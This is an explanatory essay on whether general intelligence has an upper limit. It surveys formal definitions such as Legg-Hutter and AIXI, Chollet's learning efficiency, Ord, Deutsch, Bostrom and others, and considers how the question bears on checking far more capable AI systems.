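# Is There a Ceiling on General Intelligence, and What the Answer Means for AI Alignment

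## What a ceiling on intelligence could mean

Artificial intelligence already outperforms people at some tasks and falls short of them at others, and researchers disagree about how capable it can become overall. Some think human-level general intelligence is close to a natural limit, so machines will end up only somewhat better than people, or better only at some tasks. Others think people are at an unremarkable point on a long scale, and machines could come to outthink them as thoroughly as people outthink dogs. The dispute matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, because checking the work of a system far more capable than the checker is a different job from checking the work of one about as capable. Most parties accept that there is some ceiling, a level of capability that a system cannot pass, but they disagree about how far above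 people it is and, often without noticing, about what it limits.

The debate starts from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected the resulting "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind. His definition requires the machine to surpass people but leaves open how much more intelligent it could become.

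### Intelligence as performance across all tasks

Whether intelligence has a maximum depends on how we define it. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed dozens of earlier definitions into an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turned that phrase into a formula. In their set-up, an agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is to say "one" every time, which wins half the rounds.

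The Legg-Hutter score of an agent adds up its performance over every such environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The formula defines intelligence as expected reward across all the environments in $E$. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most of the score.

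Nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments, so some weighting is unavoidable. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 predicts 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The formula also penalises narrowness. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low, below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked. The crude program can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment, while Deep Blue can do so only in chess.

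*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in choosing the weights. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of two agents can change with the reference machine, the abstract computer whose language is used to measure program length. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and say that no elegant solution exists. A person's place on this scale therefore depends partly on convention.

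### Why the score has a maximum

No environment gives a total reward above 1, and the weights have a finite sum, so the score has an upper limit. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Hutter, attains the maximum. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, initially gives simpler ones more probability, and revises those probabilities with each observation. It then considers all possible future interactions and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute $K$ in general. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, describes algorithms that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, though the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily.

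AIXI is the best agent only on average. Another agent may do better in a particular environment, and AIXI, like any other agent, would guess fair coin flips correctly half the time.

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) considers what this maximum means for Good's intelligence explosion. At face value, it makes an explosion impossible, since a quantity confined between zero and one cannot grow to infinity. Hutter gives the example of a world that contains only chess. An optimal player would search every line of play to the end of the game and choose accordingly, and nothing in that world could behave more intelligently. That search is too large to carry out, so real programs would approach the optimum without reaching it. Programs that did reach it could differ only in speed and in the information they had to work with.

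The chess world also shows that whether intelligence appears bounded depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a program's intelligence $I$ climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over some period. If we plot $1/(1-I)$ instead, it goes to infinity at the end of that period. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a player at 1 is not infinitely better than one just short of it. He adds that the real world is vastly richer than chess, possibly without limit, and that its intelligence scale might have no top.

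If intelligence has a maximum, the next question is how close people are to it. Hutter doubts that they are near the top, because people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and he sees no good argument that the series should stop with us. But he "cannot rule it out". Behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to be sensible once observers identified the right goal, so perhaps people already achieve their goals about as well as anything could. The formula cannot settle the question, because nobody can compute the human score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that the measure is computable only in the limit, which makes it awkward to turn into a practical test. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people might score only modestly compared with some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain serves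 the particular senses people have.

### Intelligence as efficiency of learning

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that performance is the wrong thing to measure. Developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data, so a strong chess program is evidence of its developers' intelligence. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same practice on tasks nobody told them about in advance, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

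His full formula is long, but he gives the contribution of each task schematically as

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and then averages over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much people value them. "Priors" means how much of the solution the system had at the start, and "experience" how much relevant new information it took in along the way. "Generalization" measures how far the simplest program that copes with the training cases would need to change before it could cope with the test cases. A task that only repeats its training cases contributes nothing.

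The two definitions differ in ways that matter for any claim about a ceiling. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing resources out of theirs. They remark that a rat with human-level learning and problem-solving would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. Chollet's definition centres on efficiency, chiefly in the use of information. He also rejects a single absolute scale, holding that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks and that researchers can meaningfully assess only the human range.

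Learning efficiency must have a ceiling, since no learner can get more information from an observation than the observation contains. But a learner at that ceiling could keep gaining skill as long as it kept gaining experience, and a less efficient learner with far more data may overtake a more efficient one. So even if people learn about as efficiently as anything can, that would not settle how far machines might exceed them in skill. In 2019 Chollet saw no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper bound, though he has since argued that people are already near the optimum.

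### Ceilings of several kinds

Even an agreed definition would not say what stops a real machine. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies the growth equations of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. The philosopher lists six places where the process could level off:

- The limits of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn things, could lose a game stacked against it, and might find chaotic systems or other agents intractable to predict.
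- The limits of intelligence per unit of resource. With perfect algorithms and hardware, a system still has only so much matter and energy to work with. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it is slow.
- The limits of the hardware paradigm. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The limits of the algorithmic paradigm. Likewise, the best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power compared with some method nobody has found.
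- The limits of training data. Existing data are thin on context and on know-how that people cannot put into words, so a very intelligent system might lack certain skills because it had nothing to learn them from.
- Earlier limits. Progress may stall before any of these because of some weakness in the AI that began the process.

Only the first of these is a ceiling in the sense of Hutter's argument. If neural networks stopped improving next year, that would be evidence of a limit on neural networks, which a new method could overcome. A large gap between people and AIXI also doesn't guarantee that engineers can build a machine that closes much of it. Ord complains that discussions of self-improvement tend to assume that it stops only at the highest possible level of intelligence, and then credit the resulting system with omniscience or perfect rationality. It might stop well below that level,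 and two separate intelligence explosions might stop at different levels.

### Reasoners, tasks and power

People who discuss a ceiling on intelligence also tend to conflate how good a single reasoner can be, how well anyone can do a given task, and how much power better reasoning brings.

AIXI concerns the quality of a single reasoner, which Hutter stresses is separate from its speed. If an agent and its surroundings both run twice as fast, only the pace of its behaviour changes. If the agent alone speeds up, it can think longer about each event and should decide better, although there may be a limit to how much extra thought can improve decisions based on a fixed amount of information. Quality is also separate from the number of reasoners, since a thousand copies of a reasoner can do more work but none is cleverer than the original.

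Some tasks have a ceiling on performance, however intelligent the reasoner is. A careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so even the most intelligent machine imaginable could do no better than draw against them. Nobody can correctly guess more than half of fair coin tosses on average. People are already at the limit of these tasks, but that is very little evidence about how close they are to the limit in tasks like designing a drug or winning a lawsuit, where nobody knows what the best possible performance would look like.

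Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering "Yes" wins the note. An intelligent player soon says yes every time and is shot for it on the thirteenth note, while a player who misses the pattern might say no and live. Good reasoning improves the odds given what the reasoner knows, but it can still lead to disaster. A small advantage can also bring a very large reward. Hutter suggests that among near-optimal agents a tiny edge in intelligence might decide which of them survives, much as split seconds decide a race. The analogy is weak, as he admits, but it shows that a low ceiling on reasoning need not mean a low ceiling on power.

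### One system, two curves

A machine's improvement can look explosive on one measure and capped on another. Ord gives the example of reliability, which engineers often measure as the mean time between failures but could also measure as the percentage of attempts that succeed. If a system's error rate falls from one in ten attempts to one in a hundred and then one in a thousand, the mean time between failures grows tenfold at each step and could in principle grow without limit. Over the same steps, the success rate rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, and it can never exceed 100%.

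Neither curve is wrong. If a job has a hundred steps that must all succeed, and errors are independent, a system that gets 99% of steps right will finish about 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right will finish about 90% of the time. The percentage scale makes the improvement from 99% to 99.9% look negligible. But the failure scale can make a system look boundlessly intelligent when it has only stopped making mistakes at one kind of work. Ord interprets the time horizon this way. This popular measure, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes half the time. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the sort of computer work in the test, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job.

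Chess ratings raise a related difficulty because the Elo scale is logarithmic. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, or an expected score of about 91%. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, and some writers conclude that their progress is linear. But the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord doubts that there is always a right answer about which scale is natural.

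### Human-level AGI and superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score as a guide to two informal levels. They define human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already outperform people in many respects.

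Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, has to surpass people in virtually every domain of human activity, which excludes specialized systems such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. It also has to surpass large groups of people. The proposed standard is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and that does so in a tenth of the time or less. The experts have only the technology of 2010, since otherwise they might build a superintelligence to do the work. A system that matched human experts in every domain without exceeding them would fall between the two levels.

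On this definition, a single ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel. So even a proof that no individual machine could reason much better than a gifted person would not rule out superintelligence. The question would then be whether enough well-organised copies of such a machine could outperform an entire research field.

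## The case that people are already near the limit

If no mind could reason much better than a gifted person, superintelligence would have to come from speed, memory and numbers alone. Several writers think people are roughly at that limit, but they disagree about its source. It might come from the mind, if human learning is already close to the best possible, from the nature of understanding, if people can already grasp anything that any mind could, or from the work itself, if most of the mistakes that trained people still make are due to chance. Any of these could be true even if the others are false.

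### Chollet's round ball

*The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, which Chollet published in 2017, two years before he defined intelligence as learning efficiency, argues that people are held back by their circumstances rather than their brains. It does not claim that the human brain is close to perfect. A brain works only together with a body, an upbringing and a culture, so improving the brain alone would not make a person more capable, just as speeding up the conveyor belt alone does not increase a factory's output. Chollet doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He also noted that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language, that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words and had nothing to read, and that people with extremely high IQs today do not run the world. He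 concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body among us, would probably be no more capable than a clever contemporary person. He also argued that no single AI could build a better one, because building such an AI takes a whole civilisation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His simplest test is to apply Chollet's argument to chimpanzees. They also depend on their bodies and surroundings, and the cleverest chimpanzee achieves little more than the rest. By Chollet's reasoning, a chimpanzee could have concluded that nothing would ever be much more intelligent than a chimpanzee.

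Yudkowsky also explains that the modest achievements of geniuses are poor evidence about minds with a different design, because human minds differ so little from one another. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. All ten come together in only about one person in a thousand, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the individual genes. Complex mental machinery must therefore be nearly universal in the species. Einstein can have had only a better-tuned version of the ordinary equipment, not a brain 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster.

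Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days, without any human games, and became far stronger than any person. No person could work out Go strategy on their own and then beat professionals. Neither the best individual nor centuries of collective study had reached the limit at Go, and he saw no strong reason why scientific reasoning should be different.

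The reason supports Chollet's view, though. Go has a perfect simulator and a definite result for every game. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare this with self-driving cars in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. This loop is much like self-play, but it took over two decades instead of a few hours because each round had to be safe on real roads. Such constraints limit how quickly a system can learn, but the system may still end up far above people.

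Chollet's essay also denied that general intelligence exists at all, partly on the strength of the No Free Lunch theorem, by which no method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that we do not face all possible problems. We face the ones that an orderly universe presents, and some methods cope with more of those than others. He illustrated this with rules for predicting coin tosses. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is ideal for one particular bent coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession is more general. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

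$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Laplace's rule starts by giving heads a probability of one half, and after 150 heads and 75 tails its estimate has risen to about two-thirds. Within a couple of hundred tosses it does about as well on any bent coin as a rule built for that coin. But if the sequence is heads, tails, tails, repeated forever, Laplace's rule settles on one-third, while a person soon sees the pattern and predicts every toss. Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction that AIXI uses, would find any pattern that a short enough program could generate. There is clearly some room to predict better than people do, but it is unclear how much better a real machine could do, since no computer can run Solomonoff induction.

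In March 2026 Chollet gave his view a different basis, in posts that the economics writer Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter Noahpinion. He wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio is the learning efficiency described in his 2019 paper, or how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, not a tower taller, because at some point the ball is so nearly spherical that further work hardly matters. Chollet grants that even smart individuals are not quite at the bound, and that machines will be faster, with unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

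The chimpanzee test does not refute this version. Chimpanzees might be like cubes and people nearly spheres, in which case the large gap below us would not show how much room is left above us. The weakness of this version is that nobody has measured how close people are to the optimum. People learn a lot from a few examples, and have often done so more efficiently than machines, but they could be ahead of other learners and still be far from the optimum.

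Whether people are near the limit also depends on the tasks. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the blogger Alex Towell accepts that people are close to the optimum in learning from few examples, but only on the sort of problem that evolution set them. People can keep about seven items in mind at once, which was enough to follow a small group of companions or the steps in making a tool, but is too few for problems in which hundreds of variables interact. Someone can write 500 variables in a notebook but still has to relate them a few at a time, and may miss a pattern that appears only when all of them vary together. Towell's example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which handles interactions among very many parts of a molecule at once. Biologists with supercomputers had struggled with the problem for decades. Chollet would find it hard to dismiss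 this objection, because he argued in his own 2019 paper that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, so people could at most be near the optimum for human kinds of tasks.

He could answer that AlphaFold is itself an external tool. People built it, and biologists use it to do what they could not do before. But that would make the limit on unaided minds much less interesting, and the dispute would be about how far people can get with machines whose reasoning they cannot follow. Towell points out that a biologist can check AlphaFold's answer by crystallising the protein. Someone who relies on a more general system may have no comparable way to check its answers.

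### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, thinks people can always catch up with the help of tools, and that this follows from what a computer is. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that if our brains lack only speed or memory, we can make up the difference with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper. He regards the claim that no such help would ever be enough as an appeal to the supernatural, because it amounts to saying that part of the world has no explanation. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* includes the relevant passages and readers' objections.

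Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch* gives the argument in more detail. One half is about hardware and the other is about software. The brain is a universal computer, meaning that its basic operations, repeated often enough, can carry out any computation that any other computer can. If an alien had a special brain region for a concept we lack, that region would still work by sending signals to the rest of the brain and adjusting its chemistry. A device that computed the same signals and adjustments could do the same for us. So the only hardware differences that matter are speed and memory, and we could add both.

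The software half of the argument concerns explanation. Deutsch holds that thinking means guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses, and that every thinking being must create knowledge in fundamentally this way. He expects the ability to arrive in a single jump, so a true artificial general intelligence would be a person in the same sense that we are. Deutsch (2019) concludes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can equalise. He therefore rejects the fear that machines will be as far above people as people are above insects.

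The hardware half rests on well-established theory. Deutsch writes in an article for the Oxford Martin School that a general-purpose computer can emulate any physical process "provided it is given enough time and memory". In the interview with Patel, he gives an example where that condition fails, the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Many versions of it would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve.

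With thirty cities, that problem has about $4.4 \times 10^{30}$ different round trips. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about ten thousand times the age of the universe. If it ran the Held–Karp algorithm instead, which saves the best partial routes and reuses them, it would need about a trillion steps, or roughly a quarter of an hour. Both programs are correct and run on the same universal machine. Universality guarantees that the machine can run the faster program, but not that anybody will find it in time.

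The same is true of minds. If Deutsch's argument works, no idea is permanently beyond our understanding. But we can't infer from it how good one mind's ideas will be, compared with another's, by a given date. Someone who would need ten years of study to understand a machine's plan can't judge today whether to approve it.

Speed alone could make a large difference. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, calculated that if computing power kept getting cheaper at its historical rate, then ten years after a human-level program was invented, the same software would run a thousand times faster than a person on hardware of the same cost. It could read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes, and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. Deutsch answers that the same technology will speed up human thought. It might, but Patel disputes that anyone can expand a brain's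 speed and memory so easily. And a person using a fast computer still reads its output at human speed.

The software half is more speculative, and Deutsch presents it that way in his book, writing, "My guess is that every AI is a person". A reader in the discussion of the book objects that carrying out a computation is not the same as understanding it. A kindergarten child could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic correctly without knowing what the steps were for. If understanding is more than computation, the proof that computers are universal does not extend to it, and we need a separate reason to believe that people can understand everything.

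Hall asks whether there is a "universal" level of learning ability, from which a mind could improve without limit, and, separately, whether people have reached it. Every animal we know of has a clear ceiling on the concepts it can form. People may be no exception, since they learn language in fixed phases and then settle into a stable view of the world. However, people have almost the same genes as chimpanzees and have spread all over the planet, and Hall thinks a difference that large calls for a difference in kind. He is most persuaded by the example of science. An individual runs out of memory and eventually dies, but the scientific community has no obvious upper bound on what it can learn, and anyone who could build a human-level machine could build one that emulated the whole community. He still suspects that the average person is just below the universal level and that researchers are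 just above it.

Deutsch would not accept that division. When Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not total a bank deposit slip, Deutsch said that a deficit so common must be in people's software. In his view, such people could learn quantum computing, but they would first have to acquire much of the culture around it, and might never want to. This preserves the principle that people are universal but makes it less important in practice. If differences in software can keep two universal explainers that far apart for a lifetime, they could also keep people far behind a machine with better software, even if people could catch up in principle.

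### People with tools, and errors that nobody can remove

Deutsch expects people to keep up with machines by extending their own minds. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of that extension has already happened. They regard intelligence as too poorly defined to compare across species, and prefer to discuss power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools now let them alter the planet's climate. To a person from before technology, we are already "superintelligent".

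They therefore argue that an AI should be compared with people who also have AI, instead of the usual comparison with people who don't. They see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent than people who have it. This fits how institutions work. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program, for example, keeps its doctors and leaves them in charge of the wards.

But a person who can hand any task to an AI need never do worse than the AI alone, so long as it does what they ask. Matching the AI therefore doesn't show that the person contributes anything, which is what matters. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people no longer contribute in chess, where a person paired with a program can hardly do better than play its moves. If most work became like chess, people with AI would still match AI alone, but they would have little to do with the decisions. The comparison also cannot by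 itself show that people would stay in control, because it assumes that the AI does what they ask, and alignment researchers worry that it may not.

Narayanan and Kapoor think few tasks are like chess. Chess rewards fast sequential calculation, which people are bad at, but most work doesn't need it. Where work does need it, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole system. They believe that in many other areas trained people are already close to the irreducible error, which is the error that even the best possible predictor would make because the outcome is partly random or unobservable.

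Some arithmetic shows what this would mean for forecasting. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose events of some kind happen 70% of the time, and nothing anyone could know beforehand would separate those that will happen from those that won't. A perfect forecaster says 70% every time and averages 0.21. Someone who always says 60% averages 0.22, so even unlimited intelligence could improve their score by only 0.01.

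The authors predict from this idea that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They stress "against their own interests" because some persuasion tests only measure whether subjects believe a claim, and others ask them to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. They admit that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings like poor calibration or limited patience. The allowance could be large, since a machine can keep working without losing patience.

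The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution on the African savanna never selected for good Brier scores, so it would be a strange coincidence if people had reached the best possible one. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that their claim concerns modern forecasters with modern training and software, not human biology. They argue that forecasting has a fairly simple computational structure, so a trained team with modest tools can get nearly everything out of the available data. The irreducible error is not fixed, since better polling lowers it and AI-assisted research on forecasting might too.

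This answers Alexander, but it makes the general claim harder to test. We can't observe the irreducible error directly, so when forecasters stop improving, they may have reached it, or they may all be missing the same clue. In the example above, someone who found a clue that separated the likely events from the unlikely ones could score well below 0.21, which would show that some of the error had been reducible. The claim that people are near the limit in many tasks therefore needs evidence for each task. Evidence that they are near it in forecasting elections would not show that they are near it in designing drugs.

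Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, and the world they describe has AI far more advanced than that of 2025. They expect AI to change the economy slowly, over decades, because it takes time to build products, change habits and reorganise institutions. Their later guide adds that this does not depend on capabilities ceasing to improve, and that readers who came round to their view because a new model disappointed them had misunderstood it. They do call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, but the limit they propose applies to certain tasks and to AI's advantage over people who use it, not to AI capabilities in general.

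### A limit on minds without a limit on machines

Noah Smith takes the possibility of a ceiling seriously, though he doesn't doubt what AI can do. He wrote in Noahpinion in 2026 that machines smarter than people had certainly arrived, citing an AI model's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. He was puzzled that little else had changed, with employment and productivity looking much as they had before.

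One explanation is that institutions are slow. Smith also considers another, which he first suggested a year earlier. People may specialise in a few mental tasks, such as finding patterns in sparse data, forming judgements and putting them into words, and may already be close to the best possible performance at them. Smith says the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but sounds like a fairly smart normal person when asked where to have lunch. This may be because nobody could be much better at choosing lunch.

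If people are near the limit, the reason would be a shortage of information. A mind can extract from its data only what the data contain, and our ability to measure the world is limited. Chaos makes this worse. If a small error in measuring a system doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend useful prediction by only ten days. Smith quotes the writer Clifford Sosin, who makes a similar point about knowledge in general, that a better reasoner can fill the gaps between known facts but does not produce new ones. This limits what a mind can learn by reasoning alone, but it is less of a limit for a system that can run experiments, and a good reasoner will also choose better experiments.

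Smith mainly argues that machines could transform the economy even if people are near the ceiling, though he does not claim to know whether they are. The simplest reason is that we can manufacture machines. The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, but a company that wants more artificial ones can build another data centre and use robots to extend their work to physical tasks. He compares this to discovering how to make more land in any city.

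Machines could also collect practical knowledge that no single person has. The German firm Zeiss makes mirrors for chip-making equipment so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Nobody at Zeiss could write down how the firm does it, because the skill consists of small tricks spread among many employees. Chinese refiners of rare earths built up a similar advantage over four decades. Smith suggests that a rival could use sensors and smart glasses to record everything its own workers do, and have an AI propose small improvements and learn from the results. This would require the AI to process a lot of data quickly, but not to be smarter than the engineers.

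Smith's last reason is harder to reconcile with a ceiling. Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws behind human communication and made little progress, and then language models learned to write like people without anyone finding such laws. Smith thinks other things may work this way, perhaps including economies, plasmas and turbulent air. They would follow what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain but orderly enough for a machine to use. If cloud laws are common, he says, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with ordinary computers could match AI at science. Members of a research team have to understand what they find and explain it to each other, which they could not do with cloud laws.

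Smith credits such discoveries to a computer's memory and its capacity for data, so he can say that machines might make them without being much more intelligent than we are. Legg and Hutter would count them as intelligence, because their score measures only what an agent achieves, not how. On their definition, a machine that could control turbulence using laws no research team could ever understand would be well past the human level, even if it were no better than Tao at everyday decisions such as what to eat for lunch.

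## The case for large gains beyond human level

People who expect machines to far exceed human intelligence usually begin with biology. The human brain evolved under constraints that have little to do with how well a mind could think, and engineers can avoid many of them. But avoiding them would not necessarily make machines think much better, and some of the strongest arguments for superintelligence do not depend on any single machine being smarter than a person.

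### Evolution and the minimum for a civilisation

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*). He says we filled that niche because we got there first. Evolution usually needs hundreds of thousands of years to change a brain much, while people went from the first farms to computers in about 12,000. If our ancestors' intelligence rose slowly, the first people able to start a civilisation would have been only just able to, and their descendants have had almost no time to evolve further. It would be a strange coincidence if that level of intelligence were also the highest possible.

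The timing is less neat than this suggests, since our species is roughly 300,000 years old and spent most of that time without farms or cities. Something besides intelligence must have been missing. The argument also puts us near a minimum without establishing where the maximum is. If the best possible mind were only slightly better than the worst mind that can start a civilisation, we would be close to both. Bostrom does undermine the idea that we must be near the top because we know of nothing more intelligent, since being first is enough to explain why we don't.

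The brain's energy use is better evidence that intelligence can exceed the human level. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the brain makes up 2% of our body weight but burns 20% of the calories we use at rest, and 65% in newborns. Communication takes four-fifths of the cortex's energy, and connecting neurons gets harder as a brain grows. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal. A larger brain could evolve only if it helped our ancestors get enough extra food and raise enough surviving children to make up for these disadvantages, whereas a data centre can draw on a power station.

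Signal speed also limits how large a brain can be, though it probably isn't what stopped ours from growing. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an extract from Bostrom's book, calculates how large a brain could be if a signal had to cross it and return within ten milliseconds. At 120 metres a second, the speed of the fastest nerve fibres, the limit is about 0.11 cubic metres, roughly eighty times the volume of a human brain. An electronic system with the same time limit could be the size of a dwarf planet.

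Machines still face some of the limits that wiring places on brains. Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist quoted in Scientific American, thinks adding brain cells very likely brings diminishing returns. AI developers have a similar problem. Genewein and colleagues point out that moving data between thousands of chips can take longer than the computation itself.

### Chimpanzees, people and culture

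Comparing humans with chimpanzees suggests that modest changes to a brain can have large effects. Our ancestors separated from theirs roughly six or seven million years ago, and the parts of the two genomes that can be aligned differ in only about 1% of their letters. Bostrom puts the human brain at about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's but only a fifth the size of a sperm whale's, so wiring must matter as well as volume. Yet people have spread over the whole planet, and the survival of chimpanzees depends largely on human decisions. Bostrom argues that if such minor changes had such large effects, the far greater changes that engineers can make to a machine will probably have even larger ones.

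This argument works only if brains made the difference. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, attributes our dominance to "the unique ingenuity of our brains". The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives most of the credit to culture. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes tests in which toddlers did about as well as chimpanzees at problems of space, quantity and cause, and stood out mainly in learning from others. He also describes how the explorers Burke and Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861 while living partly on a fern. Local Aboriginal people, who had the same kind of brain, knew how to prepare the fern safely, but the explorers did not.

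The philosopher Magnus Vinding applies this to AI in *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016). In his view, humans took over the planet by building up shared knowledge and tools, and no individual brain could have done it alone. A machine cleverer than any one person would therefore still have to outdo a civilisation.

But chimpanzees have had chances to learn human culture and have taken in little of it. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a baby chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. Gua was ahead of the boy on many tests at first, but in nine months she never learned to say a word, while he started to imitate her barks for food. So a species needs a certain kind of brain before it can build up a culture. After that, its power can grow enormously with little further change in its brain, as ours has since farming began.

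That makes the step from chimpanzee to human look like a threshold that a species crosses once, so it is weak evidence that a mind as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's would gain as much again. But it suggests that large gains can come from better ways of storing and sharing knowledge, and machines start with an advantage there. They learn from much of what people have written down, and what one machine learns can be copied to the rest.

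### Brains and data centres

Shane Legg, who devised the Legg-Hutter score with Hutter and later co-founded DeepMind, bases his case for large gains on hardware. In the 2025 Google DeepMind podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, he compares the brain with a large data centre.

| | Human brain | Large data centre | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
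| Weight | A few pounds | Several million pounds | 1 million |
| Signal frequency | 100–200 per second | 10 billion per second | 50–100 million |
| Signal speed | 30 metres a second | 300,000 kilometres a second | 10 million |

Legg concludes that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit. Cranes can lift more than we can and telescopes let us see further than the naked eye, and he expects machines to surpass us at thinking too.

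Bostrom calculates that the brain can't do much more than a hundred sequential steps in under a second, because each neuron fires at most about 200 times a second. A processor can do billions of steps in that time, and many useful algorithms need long sequences of steps. The brain makes up for its slowness by having nearly 100 billion neurons working in parallel, which is why it recognises a face at once but is slow at long division.

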